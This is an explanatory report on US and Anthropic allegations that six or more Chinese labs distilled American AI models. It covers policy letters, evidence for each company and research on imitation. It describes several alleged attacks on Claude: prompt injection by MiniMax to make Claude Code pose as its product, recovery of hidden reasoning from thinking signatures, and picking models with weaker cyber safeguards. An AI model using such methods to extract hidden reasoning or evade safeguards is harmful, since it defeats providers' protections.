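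Most of the letter is about open weights, and it never mentions China. The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, which anyone can study and change and which now supports most of the internet. They argue that such models let a startup or a university build on advanced AI without training its own, keep control of its data, and avoid depending on one supplier. They accept that a developer can't recall weights after publishing them, but say that people defending networks need models about as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in an open model.

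Only one paragraph of the letter is about distillation, and Willison called its support for the technique the only surprising part of the letter. The signatories say distillation is widely used to improve, evaluate and validate models, and belongs to a long tradition of building on existing technology. They don't call it essential, although Caixin Global's summary does. They also accept part of the agencies' case, writing that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns". They want the government to address those concerns through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" rather than sweeping restrictions.

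The signatories give no examples of such frameworks. A provider could presumably sue a company that opened accounts under false names, close the accounts, or sell the right to train on its replies for a higher price. But a provider can only sue someone it can identify, and transfer stations hide their customers. The information sharing that the agencies recommended in September would therefore help with the remedy the critics prefer.

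The letter conflicts with the advisory less than it may appear to, because the agencies and the White House both accept ordinary distillation and the agencies' recommendations are voluntary. The critics had more reason to worry about bans and sanctions, which could make using Moonshot's Kimi K3 legally risky even for Americans who had no part in its training. Even sanctions on Moonshot alone might affect a startup whose product runs on K3 much as a ban would.

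Nvidia's letter does not define "targeted", so companies with different interests could sign it. By August the signatories included three of the four developers whose models the six Chinese companies allegedly copied: OpenAI, Google and xAI (through its owner, SpaceX). The research group EleutherAI and Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, had also signed.

Anthropic, the fourth developer, had not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July on the company's website. He agreed that targeted legal and commercial frameworks were the right response to distillation, and said this was what he meant by a crackdown on industrial-scale operations. He also said Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop China's army from using a model trained in secret, and would be unlikely to affect criminals,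 since they are rarely legitimate American businesses.

Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about safety. He doubted that wide access to powerful models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

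He also described the distillation operations as "backed by an authoritarian state". Six weeks later, the agencies claimed only that the Chinese government was likely aware of them.

### The startups' appeal

After Kimi K3 appeared, nearly 200 startups and other technology companies made a narrower request. Through a new group, the Little Tech Association, they wrote to ask Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. The signatories included Proton, a privacy company, and Y Combinator, a startup investor. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, they argued that American leadership requires excellent American open-weight models and continued access to those already available worldwide.

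The founders' main argument is about cost. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, predicted that a ban would immediately put hundreds of companies out of business and force the rest to spend their money on Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The association added that a ban would not stop the models from spreading. If so, foreign competitors could keep using them while American startups paid more.

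Doshi's prediction is probably too pessimistic, because a startup could switch to an American open-weight model such as Inkling. It might get worse results or have to rebuild part of its product, but most companies would survive that. Still, many American companies do seem to depend on Chinese models. A document from Senator Cotton's office cites an estimate that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on them. Large companies use them too. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash, which later signed the July letter, plans to keep its most sensitive work with an American provider and move routine analysis to cheaper Chinese models.

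The startups' case does not depend on whether Moonshot copied Claude. If Moonshot did, the startups are benefiting from copying they took no part in, and Anthropic loses when a rival trains on Claude's replies and again when customers leave for the rival's model. The startups did not ask the government to ignore this. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer" to deal with real security concerns. A White House official told reporters that nobody had seriously discussed a blanket ban.

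### Muse Glimmer

On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model distilled from Muse Spark, the company's much larger proprietary model. Muse Glimmer has about 30 billion parameters and can run on a good personal computer. The same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a long essay defending distillation.

In an account that IT-Online reprinted, Meta says it used distillation at several stages of training Muse Glimmer. In pretraining, the model learned from Muse Spark's raw scores for each possible next token, much as in Hinton and colleagues' method. Meta then trained it on longer documents and more records of agents at work, with fuller reasoning traces. In the last stage, Meta combined supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes its own replies and the teacher model's assessment of them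 guides the training.

Muse Glimmer 30B performed well for its size. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* reports that the model beat Google's Gemma4-31B on all 12 measures of agent work and coding, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on seven of them. Meta says it is generally less capable than Muse Spark.

Meta's Muse Glimmer supports the letter's claim that distillation is a normal way to build models, but it does not rebut the agencies' complaint. Meta owned the teacher model, so it needed no one's permission and could train on more than the teacher's replies. The release therefore can't show how much a company could learn from a rival's replies alone.

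In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that all AI models derive from human knowledge. He defended learning from other companies' models too, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and argued that the United States can't lead in open models if it restricts this kind of learning.

Zuckerberg's principle goes well beyond the July letter, which Meta also signed. The letter makes an exception for unlawful extraction, but the principle, taken literally, has none for replies obtained with a false account or after agreeing not to train on them. Meta has not always followed the principle. Its 2023 licence for Llama 2 barred people from using the model's output to improve other language models.

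Zuckerberg shared the government's aim of staying ahead of China. He called export controls on chips successful and wanted them to continue. But he opposed restricting foreign open-weight models because he thought it would leave Americans with worse AI to choose from.

Meta also said it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). If the licence is as permissive as Muse Glimmer's, Chinese companies could lawfully use a strong American model as a teacher on their own machines. They would not need transfer stations, at least for the skills that Muse Spark can teach.

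### Training on other people's work

Anthropic got little sympathy when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that commentators pointed out the company had itself trained on other people's work without asking. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate collections. That came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

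American developers have generally defended training on copyrighted text as fair use, the part of US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Their critics say that if a model may learn from a novelist's writing without the novelist's consent, it is hard to see why another model may not learn from Claude's output.

Anthropic replies that it objects to how the Chinese companies got text from its models, not to distillation as such. Its complaint is that they used fake accounts, breached its terms and evaded its regional limits.

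But the authors' lawsuit was also about how a company got its text. A judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, and the claim that led to the settlement concerned the pirated copies. The comparison holds well here, and may even favour the Chinese companies. Someone paid for their access to Claude, though perhaps at a reseller's discount and without buying any right to train on the replies, while nobody paid the authors for the pirated copies until they sued. The authors also held copyright in their books, whereas an AI company's claim to own its model's replies is doubtful.

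The comparison is weaker on consent. Anyone who opens a Claude account accepts terms that forbid using the replies to build a competing model, but a person who buys a novel usually accepts no such terms. Forum posts are a closer match. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped the site and broken its user agreement. Anthropic disputes the claims. If Reddit is right, Anthropic used Reddit's text in breach of its terms, which is much of what it accuses the Chinese companies of doing with Claude's replies.

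A model trained on Claude's coding answers competes directly with Claude for customers, while a model trained on half a million books rarely replaces any particular one, though it may reduce demand for some kinds of writing. A company that distills a model can also choose its own questions and get worked answers to them, which it can't do with books.

Even where the comparison holds, it mainly affects how much sympathy Anthropic deserves. It doesn't show whether the six companies did what the agencies allege, and the agencies' concern about China's military doesn't depend on how Anthropic acquired its books. Treating distillation and training data consistently could also mean stricter rules for everyone, which many authors would prefer. Zuckerberg, who asked Washington to rethink its policies on both, would loosen the rules instead, which is also consistent but would leave authors with less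 control over their work.

### What each side stands to gain

*As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Huang called Chinese open models such as Kimi "excellent" and said Americans should embrace them. He had a commercial reason to say so, because open-weight models spread demand for Nvidia's AI chips across more customers. Any business that runs one has to buy or rent hardware. When a few companies sell access to closed models, those companies buy most of the chips, and some of them, like Google, also design their own. Microsoft, which sells cloud services, and Dell, which sells servers, also profit when more companies run their own models. But Nvidia also gains from closed models, since their developers are among the largest buyers of computing power.

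Meta earns its money mainly from advertising, so it has less to lose than Anthropic or OpenAI if models become cheap. Nolan suggested that it was also trying to regain momentum and reassure investors after its recent models fell short of its rivals'. A company that is behind gains more than the leader does from being allowed to learn from others' models. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026).

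Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, and cheap alternatives threaten their prices. The stakes are especially clear for Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October. It had cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but had committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It needs much more revenue to pay for that. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of fear of AI to obtain rules that competitors would struggle to meet.

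Amodei's position on bans is some evidence against Sacks's charge, because he called a ban on Chinese models useless for his purposes even though Anthropic would have been one of the main beneficiaries. But a crackdown on distillation would also protect Anthropic's business, and opposing one measure that would help the company doesn't show that he is indifferent to the others.

OpenAI has taken both sides, complaining to Congress about DeepSeek in February, signing the letter in July and accusing Moonshot in September. These positions are compatible because the letter condemns unlawful extraction. OpenAI also gave up little by signing, and it left Anthropic alone in publicly defending a business model that OpenAI and Google still depend on, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed.

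The remedies each executive recommends fit his company's interests. Amodei would stop sales of powerful chips to China, which would cost Nvidia revenue but cost Anthropic nothing. Huang would keep Chinese open models available, which helps Nvidia and puts pressure on Anthropic's prices. Zuckerberg would keep the chip controls and loosen the rules on distillation, which suits Meta because it buys chips and is trying to catch up.

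## What each of the six companies is accused of, and on what evidence

The July letter's signatories and Amodei all say they want targeted remedies, which require evidence of what each company did. Most of the public detail comes from the September advisory and from Anthropic, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February and Alibaba in June. The longest account is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September threat report covering seven Chinese labs.

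### How Anthropic traced the traffic

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese lab usually reaches it through accounts in other people's names. In February Anthropic said it had identified who was behind these accounts by comparing IP addresses, request metadata, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases other companies had seen the same users on their own platforms. Anthropic claimed "high confidence" in identifying all three labs.

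DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product plans.

Shared payments and timing show that accounts were connected, but not who controlled them. A link to named researchers is much better evidence, since an employee is unlikely to send many thousands of requests without the employer's knowledge. The match with product plans is weaker evidence, because Chinese companies release models so often that a launch will follow almost any burst of traffic.

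Resellers make it more likely that Anthropic will attribute requests to the wrong company. Anthropic reported in September that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to separate the requests in those accounts by company. It has not explained how it does this, and an error would add one company's exchanges to another's total.

Some of its claims concern what happened inside the labs, such as which replies they saved for training. The evidence for these claims probably came from the content of the labs' requests, since account records alone would not be enough. Several labs allegedly used Claude to build or run parts of their training systems. If a lab asks Claude to fix the program that collects Claude's answers, the program's code passes through Anthropic's servers.

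Anthropic has published no request logs or account identifiers for these cases. The same threat report lists web domains and network addresses for a fraudulent network of dating apps, so that others can look for them, but none for the distillation campaigns. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators privately with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. The secrecy is understandable, because publishing the indicators could help the accused companies avoid detection, but it means outsiders have to trust a company that competes with those it accuses.

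According to SecureWorld, the agencies report that DeepSeek asked models to narrate their reasoning step by step and that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Anthropic had reported both in February, so on these points the advisory probably adds the government's endorsement but no new observations.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. The NSA, CISA and FBI say it distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025: four versions of Claude, two of Gemini, five of GPT, and Grok 4. The skills it allegedly sought included legal work, question answering, coaching, creative and professional writing, and work as an agent.

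The agencies name R1 and V3 as the DeepSeek models that benefited. CyberScoop named "R1 and R3", probably by mistake, since DeepSeek has released no R3. Caixin Global's summary mentions only R1.

DeepSeek kept the names V3 and R1 for several later versions, so the release dates matter:

| American model on the agencies' list | Release | Earliest DeepSeek version it could have helped |
|---|---|---|
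| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | Original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3 update of March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1 update of 28 May 2025, though six days is very short |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, about two weeks later |
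| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI has not sold models under exactly those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the small versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

So at most four of the 12 could have contributed to the original V3 and R1. If the others contributed to later versions, the campaign must have continued past mid-2025, when the agencies say it ended.

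In February Anthropic attributed just over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, by far the smallest of its three totals. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it. Others asked for acceptable ways to answer politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. Such answers would have little use outside a chatbot for the Chinese market.

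The September figure is about 80 times higher, at more than 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July 2026. Anthropic says that DeepSeek checked its customers' requests for text that identified coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, secretly had Claude Opus answer some of these users' requests, and saved exchanges for training.

Anthropic did not say how many of the 12.1 million were relayed requests. Relaying has an advantage over generating prompts in bulk, because real programmers' requests are varied and look like ordinary use.

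Anthropic says the relayed material included working passwords for a Russian government database and plans for a Chinese police system that compares people's movements with police records. If DeepSeek did relay this material, it also exposed its customers' data to an American company, probably without telling them.

The July exchanges came too late for V3, R1 or the V4 model that DeepSeek described in June. They could have helped a later model such as V4.1-Flash, but Anthropic did not name one.

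OpenAI presented its evidence in a February memo to Congress. According to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees used third-party routers and masking techniques to get around its regional restrictions and collect ChatGPT's answers. Caixin Global's summary adds that most of the hostile activity OpenAI saw came from China, with occasional traces from Russia. OpenAI worded its complaint cautiously, but it has its own records, so its complaint gives Anthropic's independent support, which a government statement based on Anthropic's findings would not.

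DeepSeek's published denials concern OpenAI's data and the original V3 and R1, and leave Claude out.

### Moonshot AI

Moonshot was founded in Beijing in 2023, and Alibaba is one of its investors. The agencies say Moonshot has run its campaign since at least mid-2025, seeking skills in software engineering and mathematics, as well as material for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They say it trained Kimi K2 on answers from GPT-4o and K3 on answers from Claude Fable 5.

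CyberScoop counted 18 American models on Moonshot's list, the longest of the six, but only 16 are distinct. "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which also appears under its proper name, and "Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking" is Sonnet 4.5 with its reasoning mode switched on. One of the 16 is GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and could have taught Moonshot very little by 2025.

In February Anthropic attributed over 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. They covered coding, data analysis, images, and agents that use tools or operate a computer. They came from hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one campaign. Later Moonshot allegedly focused on reconstructing Claude's reasoning traces.

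By September the total for May to July 2026 alone had exceeded 23 million. Anthropic says that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, sent customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

One of the people affected, whom Anthropic believes to be linked to China's army, allegedly gave what looked like Kimi a surveillance archive from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether one person was behaving abnormally. An engineer at a large state-owned company allegedly exposed internal code and passwords from several Chinese companies in the same way. It is hard to see why Moonshot would have accepted that risk unless it valued Claude's answers highly, either for training or to make Kimi look better.

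Anthropic also says Moonshot got past the protection on Claude's reasoning. Claude returns a code, called a thinking signature, in place of its full reasoning. When the customer sends the code back later in the conversation, Anthropic's system retrieves the reasoning so that Claude can continue from it. Moonshot allegedly saved the codes, opened new conversations and got Claude to turn each code back into the original reasoning. DeepSeek allegedly did the same.

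That is good evidence of purpose, if Anthropic's account is right, because a customer who only wants Claude's answers has no need to recover thousands of hidden traces. The 23 million figure is weaker evidence, because Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it relayed. Any it didn't save would have served customers without being used for training.

Much less public evidence supports the charge about Fable 5. Kratsios made the charge on 22 July, about a week after K3 appeared, though CyberScoop dated it to June, before K3 was out. The agencies repeated it in September and called the data "significant", without giving a number.

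Moonshot objects that Fable 5 had been public for only about two weeks before K3's release. Moonshot could have collected plenty of answers in that time. At the average rate implied by Anthropic's total, about 250,000 exchanges a day, two weeks would yield 3.5 million, more than four times the number of samples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. But Moonshot would then have had to filter the answers, train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on them and test the result before the release. It seems possible that Moonshot added a small number of Fable 5's answers late in training, but unlikely that they played a large role.

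Anthropic's September report is a further reason for doubt. The company wrote that the campaigns it had attributed to specific labs targeted its Opus models, and that most of the requests Moonshot relayed in those ten days went to Opus. It said that only one distillation case involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and Z.AI is the only lab it describes as targeting Fable. Anthropic covered Moonshot's conduct in detail for the months in question, and it had strong reason to mention a successful campaign against its best public model.

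Both accounts could be true. Moonshot could have bought recorded Fable 5 conversations from a reseller, which would not show up in its own requests. The agencies may also have intelligence that Anthropic lacks. For now, the published evidence that Moonshot collected Claude's reasoning for training is fairly strong, but the claim that Fable 5 shaped K3 depends on the government's assertion.

Moonshot has denied that K3 is a distilled copy of other models, but hasn't published its training data.

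### Alibaba

Alibaba's models have spread further than those of the other five companies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counted over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If Qwen learned from Claude, some of these models may have inherited part of what it learned.

The agencies say that in late 2025 Alibaba distilled "Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, and GPT-5". This list is vaguer than those for DeepSeek and Moonshot, because Claude 4 is a generation of models that includes versions of both Opus and Sonnet. They list the distilled skills as software engineering, customer service dialogue, and the creation of images and characters. They say the Qwen family benefited but don't name a version.

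Anthropic wrote to the Senate in June that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Caixin Global. In September, Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest it had ever measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

Anthropic says Alibaba added the same instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text markers before answering. Software then saved the reasoning and converted it into examples for supervised fine-tuning. The requests mainly concerned long tasks for agents, software engineering, and kernels, the small programs that run a model's arithmetic on a chip. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second group.

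Volume alone would not prove distillation, because a large technology company could have thousands of engineers using Claude at work. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary development, including work on its reinforcement learning systems. The fixed instruction is better evidence because it makes every reply longer and more expensive, and a company that only wanted working code would have little reason to use it.

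Anthropic says the answers helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 in February 2026, so the exchanges counted from May onwards came too late to train the original release. Either Alibaba had begun earlier, as the agencies say, or the answers went into later updates to Qwen 3.5.

The size of this campaign leads to a different conclusion than the February figures did. At Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens and cost roughly $23 million to $57 million at the $15 per million tokens assumed earlier. Lambert made his estimate for other companies' traffic, and part of the total would be cheaper prompt tokens, so these figures could easily be several times too high. Even so, this would be a major purchase, too large for an engineer's side project.

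Alibaba may not have paid the full price. Anthropic alleges that resellers open accounts with stolen credit cards and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. But for Alibaba's largest group of accounts, Anthropic mentions virtual payment cards, which can be legal, and it does not say that Alibaba knew of any theft.

The agencies and Anthropic describe periods about half a year apart. Each account makes the other more plausible, but neither confirms the other's details.

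### MiniMax

MiniMax is known outside China for its companion chatbot Talkie, its video generator Hailuo and its language models. The agencies say it improved its M2 model in late 2025 with reasoning traces and software engineering skills from versions of Claude and Gemini. The versions they list include Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, about three weeks after M2, so it could only have helped M2's successors.

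They also say that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into believing it was a MiniMax product. It used prompt injection, which means putting instructions into the text a model reads in order to change its behaviour. A company might do this so that Claude's answers would already carry its own name when it used them for training. It might also do this to offer Claude Code to its staff or customers under another name, which would be deceptive but would not be distillation.

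MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure. The requests focused on coding agents and tool use. Anthropic noticed the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, so Anthropic could follow the campaign from the collection of answers to the model's launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

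The agencies treat the speed of this switch as a sign of planning, according to SecureWorld. The speed alone is ambiguous, since many ordinary customers also move to a new model on the day it appears, often by changing one line of code. Anthropic's chance to watch the whole process matters more. If it saw the skills MiniMax was collecting appear in the finished model, that would be some of the best evidence in the dispute, but Anthropic has not published such a comparison.

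In September Anthropic added that MiniMax runs a reseller through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. The reseller offers only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic infers that MiniMax set it up to collect conversations between users and American models. This would give MiniMax varied prompts, along with answers that other people had paid for, but the reseller could also be run for profit. Anthropic did not say how many exchanges MiniMax had collected this way.

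MiniMax did not immediately respond in April when reporters asked about the State Department's cable, according to Dawn, and it did not respond in September either.

### StepFun

Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive, founded StepFun in Shanghai in 2023. The company is probably the least known of the six outside China, and the public case against it comes almost entirely from the advisory.

The agencies say that StepFun distilled nine models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agent skills of its Step 4 model. Four were versions of Claude (Opus 4.1 and 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) and five were GPT models, from GPT-5 Mini to GPT-5.2. All nine were on sale by December 2025, so this list fits the alleged dates better than DeepSeek's does. According to SecureWorld, the agencies also say that StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work evenly among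 them.

These claims are specific, and whoever compiled them seems to have had access to account records or to StepFun's internal arrangements. But the agencies didn't publish how many exchanges or tokens were StepFun's alone. Pooling accounts is also a cheap way to give a whole company access to a coding assistant, so without the prompts, an outsider can't tell whether StepFun's staff were collecting training data or just sharing subscriptions.

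StepFun is the only one of the six that Anthropic has not publicly accused. Anthropic's September report covers distillation campaigns it found after February, and StepFun's alleged campaign may have ended by then. That doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't name StepFun in February either, but Anthropic may not have had enough evidence.

### Z.AI

Z.AI grew out of a research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing and has since listed its shares, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). In mid-2026 its GLM-5.2 led all open-weight models on a nine-test index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that it scored 51, compared with 56 for Claude Opus 4.8, 55 for GPT-5.5, and 44 each for DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3.

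SecureWorld reports that the agencies accuse Z.AI of distilling billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' reasoning. These are the two American models that score just ahead of Z.AI's. The scores are consistent with the accusation, but Z.AI could also have reached them through its own work.

Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges to Z.AI over 17 days in June and July, with over 3 million of them in ten days in June. In that period Z.AI collected reasoning traces from Opus 4.8, switching between 273 fraudulent accounts to avoid detection. It then sent the traces back to Claude to clean up for training Z.AI's GLM models. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in this cleaning system.

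Z.AI also allegedly had Claude score training data, write tasks with solutions and tests, and judge other models' answers. Anthropic had accused DeepSeek in February of seeking similar help with reinforcement learning, but Z.AI allegedly handed more steps of the process to Claude. Claude may have handled the same trace several times, so the number of exchanges may overstate the amount of new material.

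Anthropic's most serious claim about Z.AI concerns hacking skills. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Z.AI's researchers allegedly used public collections of software flaws to build "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They then collected solutions from another American lab's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them.

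According to Anthropic, Z.AI wanted Fable's solutions but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards made the attempts much less productive. Its employees then chose Opus 4.6 and the other lab's model expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. Anthropic does not name the other lab, but it could plausibly be OpenAI, since the agencies list GPT-5.5 among Z.AI's targets.

A claim about why employees made a choice needs evidence of what they wrote or said. They may have explained their reasons in requests to Claude, but Anthropic quotes nothing. The story also makes Fable, Anthropic's newest product at the time, look good, although it makes an older Claude model look worse. Capture-the-flag exercises are a standard way to train people who defend networks, so they do not prove that Z.AI wanted a model for attacks. They still make this allegation the most directly relevant to the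 NSA's warning about Chinese cyber capabilities. Anthropic has not said how much better GLM 5.3 became at hacking.

### Xiaomi and SenseTime

The agencies named six companies and Anthropic named seven. Anthropic left out StepFun and added Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, and SenseTime, which is best known for facial recognition.

Xiaomi allegedly saved conversations between customers and its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to get better answers for training. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 requests from more than 1,500 accounts over 20 days in March and April. It suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro partly to attract programmers whose requests it could reuse, since most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Free trials are a common way to launch a model, so the timing is suggestive at most.

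SenseTime allegedly bought recorded conversations with Claude from data vendors. If labs can buy such records, a provider that counts only the requests a lab sends will miss the conversations the lab buys. This is one reason Anthropic's totals could be too low, even though they include some exchanges that had nothing to do with training.

The agencies also do not seem to have just copied Anthropic's list, since theirs leaves out Xiaomi and SenseTime. They have not explained why. Their information may have come from an earlier period, or they may have lacked evidence of their own.

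### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

All the evidence so far comes from American companies and agencies. Reuters instead reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents written by Chinese institutions, as AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported in November. Reuters found that Chinese entities were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic ones. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), which carried the same Reuters story, noted that this could weaken the effect of American chip controls.

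An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found military researchers using output from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that regards such distillation as a threat, provided part of that material. But Reuters checked the documents itself and found about two dozen more military cases, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*.

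This evidence does not depend on secret logs. A Chinese engineer who writes in a paper that GPT generated the training data has no obvious reason to make it up. The reviews therefore make it very hard to defend the Commerce Ministry's claim in July that Chinese developers do not distil American models at all.

The papers and patents are much less useful for judging the six companies. Reuters's main finding is about "Chinese entities", a far larger group. According to News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026), the review found that output from American models was used to train smaller systems, but it remains uncertain how common the practice is and how much it affects the technology race. A university's experiment with a small model doesn't show what Alibaba used to train Qwen 3.7. Papers and patents are also unlikely to mention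 false accounts, which are central to the American complaint.

The documents make the accusers' task harder in one respect. If hundreds of Chinese groups are collecting answers from Claude and GPT, many of them probably use the same resellers as the six companies. A provider that sees repetitive prompts from a Chinese transfer station therefore has many more suspects to rule out.

### The allegations side by side

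Anthropic's September totals are hard to compare because they cover periods of different lengths, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out. Dividing each total by its number of days gives about 1.6 million exchanges a day for Alibaba, 860,000 for DeepSeek, 250,000 for Moonshot and 200,000 for Z.AI. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. DeepSeek may have been unusually busy in the two weeks its total covers, so the rate can't be reliably projected over a whole year.

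The periods, models and skills in the table are those the agencies allege. The exchange counts are Anthropic's.

| Company | Period | American models | Skills sought | Chinese model said to have benefited | Exchanges with Claude | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Reasoning, legal work, writing, agents | V3 and R1 | Over 150,000 (February disclosure); over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 | Denied deliberate use of OpenAI's data for the original V3 and R1 |
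| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 entries, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok | Software engineering, mathematics | Kimi K2 and K3 | Over 3.4 million (February disclosure); over 23 million from May to July 2026 | Denied that K3 is a distilled copy |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Opus and Sonnet; GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation | Qwen family | Over 151 million from May to July 2026 | No response |
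| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Versions of Claude and Gemini | Reasoning, software engineering | M2 | Over 13 million (February disclosure) | No response |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine, from Claude and GPT | Coding, agents | Step 4 | None published | No response |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Reasoning | GLM family, according to Anthropic | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July 2026 | No response |

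## How much ability passes through a model's answers

A count of exchanges shows roughly how much text a company collected, but not how much its model improved. Researchers can measure the improvement by testing a student model before and after training it on a teacher model's answers. Published results range from a small loss to a gain of more than 45 percentage points, depending on the skill, the student, and whether the answers include the reasoning behind them.

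### From style to skill

In the best-known early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained student models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of text, much of it from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people had typed into Google, the largest student got 20% right before this training and 15% after. It had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and the raters often missed its mistakes.

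Imitation worked better when the researchers targeted a single skill. They had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test, and training on these raised the same student model's score to 27%, not far below ChatGPT's 31%. They concluded that a company could copy one skill this way, but would need better pretraining to make a generally better model.

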